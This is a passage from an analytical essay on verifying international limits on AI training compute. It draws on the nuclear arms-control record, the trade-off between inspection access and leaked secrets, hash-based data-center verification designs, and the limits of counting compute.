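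A pause that began today could avoid some of these problems by shutting data centers down, because inspectors can check that a data center is off without knowing how to tell training from inference. David (in Somerville) says verification tools would let the data centers turn back on. On that view, better tools would mainly make a pause cheaper. They would do less to raise confidence in compliance, because even a total shutdown would not rule out chips running at hidden sites.

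### The nuclear track record

Arms control provides a record of how verification has worked in practice. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed three kinds of nuclear agreement: those against the spread of nuclear weapons, those limiting American and Russian arsenals, and test bans. The strongest verification system for each kind has had no known major failures. Each system faced at most a few known attempts at a serious violation and detected them all.

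Earlier, weaker verification systems failed. IAEA safeguards repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, including in Iraq, but in every case the state gave up its weapons programme or others discovered it before it produced a weapon.

A few successes give little information about a system's detection probability. If the system detects each violation with probability q, it will detect n violations in a row with probability q^n. The table gives the lowest q for which it would detect n in a row at least 5% of the time.

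| Known attempts, all detected | Lowest plausible detection probability |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |

A system that has caught three cheats out of three could therefore have a detection probability as low as 37%. To show that the probability is at least 90%, inspectors would need to catch 29 in a row.

Even this is too generous, because it counts only known attempts. Suppose a system catches half of all violations and states make six attempts. On average it will catch three, and the public record will show three attempts, all of them caught. This is what Amrom Katz got right when he remarked that nobody has found what the Soviets successfully hid.

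Confidence can grow somewhat with time, because secret programmes often come to light through a defector, a war or a change of government, as the Iraqi and Soviet programmes did. Decades without such a revelation are some evidence that little was hidden. The first three years of a compute pause would provide hardly any such evidence, and a violator might need only that long.

Baker's main conclusion is that, with suitable preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying rules on large-scale AI training would be no worse than ones that states managed in nuclear arms control. He points out that each of the strong nuclear systems followed a weaker one, and recommends building an incomplete system early so that governments can close the gaps quickly when they have the political will. This is sensible advice, but the analogy with nuclear arms control has a weakness. Governments could learn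 from Iraq because it had not finished a bomb. If one successful violation of a compute pause were decisive, they would learn how to improve the system too late.

### What inspection gives away

Better access usually makes verification more reliable, but states have reasons to refuse it. Daley, in War on the Rocks, draws on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on why arms control is so rare. A state needs to see enough to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access can reveal the rival's weaknesses, which the state could exploit in a later crisis or war. The problem is worst when satellites and spies are not enough and inspectors have to enter places where forbidden and permitted work go on side by side.

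Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is large, does not move and has one purpose, so a satellite can count it without revealing much else. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of trade secrets. AI data centers fall in between. They are big and use a lot of power, but the same chips may serve customers, scientists and the military.

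An inspector checking whether a training run stayed below its limit may ask how many chips there are, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. The answers could also show how fast a country can mobilise its compute, which sites do military work, and how a leading laboratory organises its research. Even a series of harmless-looking totals might reveal when a laboratory runs its experiments, and a rival could store the data and analyse it later with better AI.

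Daley thinks these pressures reinforce each other. A state that fears spying restricts what inspectors may see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement on the other side use that doubt to demand stricter verification, which requires more access and increases the fear of spying. Better analysis of the available data could reveal more about compliance, but it would also let the inspecting state extract more secrets. Daley concludes that a more technically capable monitor can make agreement harder.

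In Gan's model, states pay for monitoring only up to a ceiling, and lost secrets would count toward that ceiling. A method with an excellent detection rate could therefore be useless because neither side would allow it.

The loop is plausible, but arms control did not always go that way. Baker notes that nearly every country has disclosed where its nuclear energy facilities are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. They also accepted on-site inspections at some of those bases, first for intermediate-range missiles and later for the more sensitive long-range ones. Experience with limited access apparently made the next step easier. Daley himself hopes to slow the loop, mainly through monitoring that lets the inspected state control and check what information leaves.

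### Designs that reveal less

Engineers are trying to answer one question about a data center without exposing everything else in it. Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* gives the most detailed design. The design relies on hashes, which are short codes computed from data. Anyone with the data can recompute its hash, but nobody can recover the data from the hash, and even a slight change to the data changes the hash.

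Network taps in the data center compute hashes of all traffic to and from the chips. The inspecting state receives only the hashes, while the operator keeps the data. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the operator has to put the matching data into a sealed computer system on site. If the operator has altered the data, the hashes will not match. The system examines the data, reruns some of the work, and releases only an answer in a form both sides agreed on in advance, such as whether the work was permitted inference.

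Each side can build its own simple devices and compare the results, so neither has to trust a complicated chip made by the other. Guards and cameras protect the wiring. Cankaya's targets are for the equipment to cost less than a tenth as much as the chips it monitors, ideally less than a hundredth, and to be ready within weeks or months using existing parts. Cankaya's document is a working draft, and Amodo's rack is an early step towards testing something similar.

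If it works, the design would weaken the first step of Daley's loop, because a state could permit thorough checks without handing over its data. Guards and inspectors would still learn some things by being on site. A state must also believe that the sealed system does not leak, and Daley says it is still unproven that any design could guarantee this against a hostile government. He mentions recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six small verification tasks, but these were much smaller than verifying a whole data center.

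*Verification for International AI Governance*, the Oxford report, is more hopeful. Its 27 authors made pessimistic assumptions about the technology and the politics, but still concluded that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances, and some with only existing hardware. Rules on AI development in data centers could become verifiable within a few years if governments made a serious effort. One scheme would put purpose-built verification devices in data centers and create a shared data center for confidential analysis, which both sides would check. The authors are much less hopeful about verifying rules for AI in weapons and other mobile devices.

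This conclusion does not contradict the limited test results, because a method can use known technology and still need years of engineering before anyone can say how often it works. The Oxford report judges that such a system can be built, which is different from estimating its detection probability. Miles Brundage worked on both the Oxford report and the six-layer one, so their similar conclusions are not fully independent.

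### Doubts about counting compute

Some doubts would remain even if the instruments worked perfectly. Traditional arms control counts and caps objects such as missiles, which change little from year to year and have only the use the treaty limits. Chips have many uses, and the same number of them can do more each year.

Daley accepts monitoring compute for now, because a large training run is a visible industrial event that produces evidence before the model is finished. He does not think this will last, because algorithms are improving and more compute is being used after training. Inspectors could then correctly report compliance every time while the danger grew.

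Cankaya objects to relying on totals for a different reason. Knowing how much computing a state did, or how much of it was training, reveals little about which models it ran or what it used them for. He therefore wants evidence about each computing job. This could help verify many more kinds of rule, but it also requires far more data from inside the other side's data centers, and so much more trust in verification designs that nobody has yet tested at scale.

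These objections matter more for some agreements than for others. A short ban on the largest training runs needs only a rough count of chips, because a violation would involve tens of thousands of them and algorithms would have little time to improve. Both objections apply much more strongly to a ten-year pause that still allows inference. Such a pause would need the detailed monitoring that Cankaya describes, and its parties would have to keep changing what they measure.
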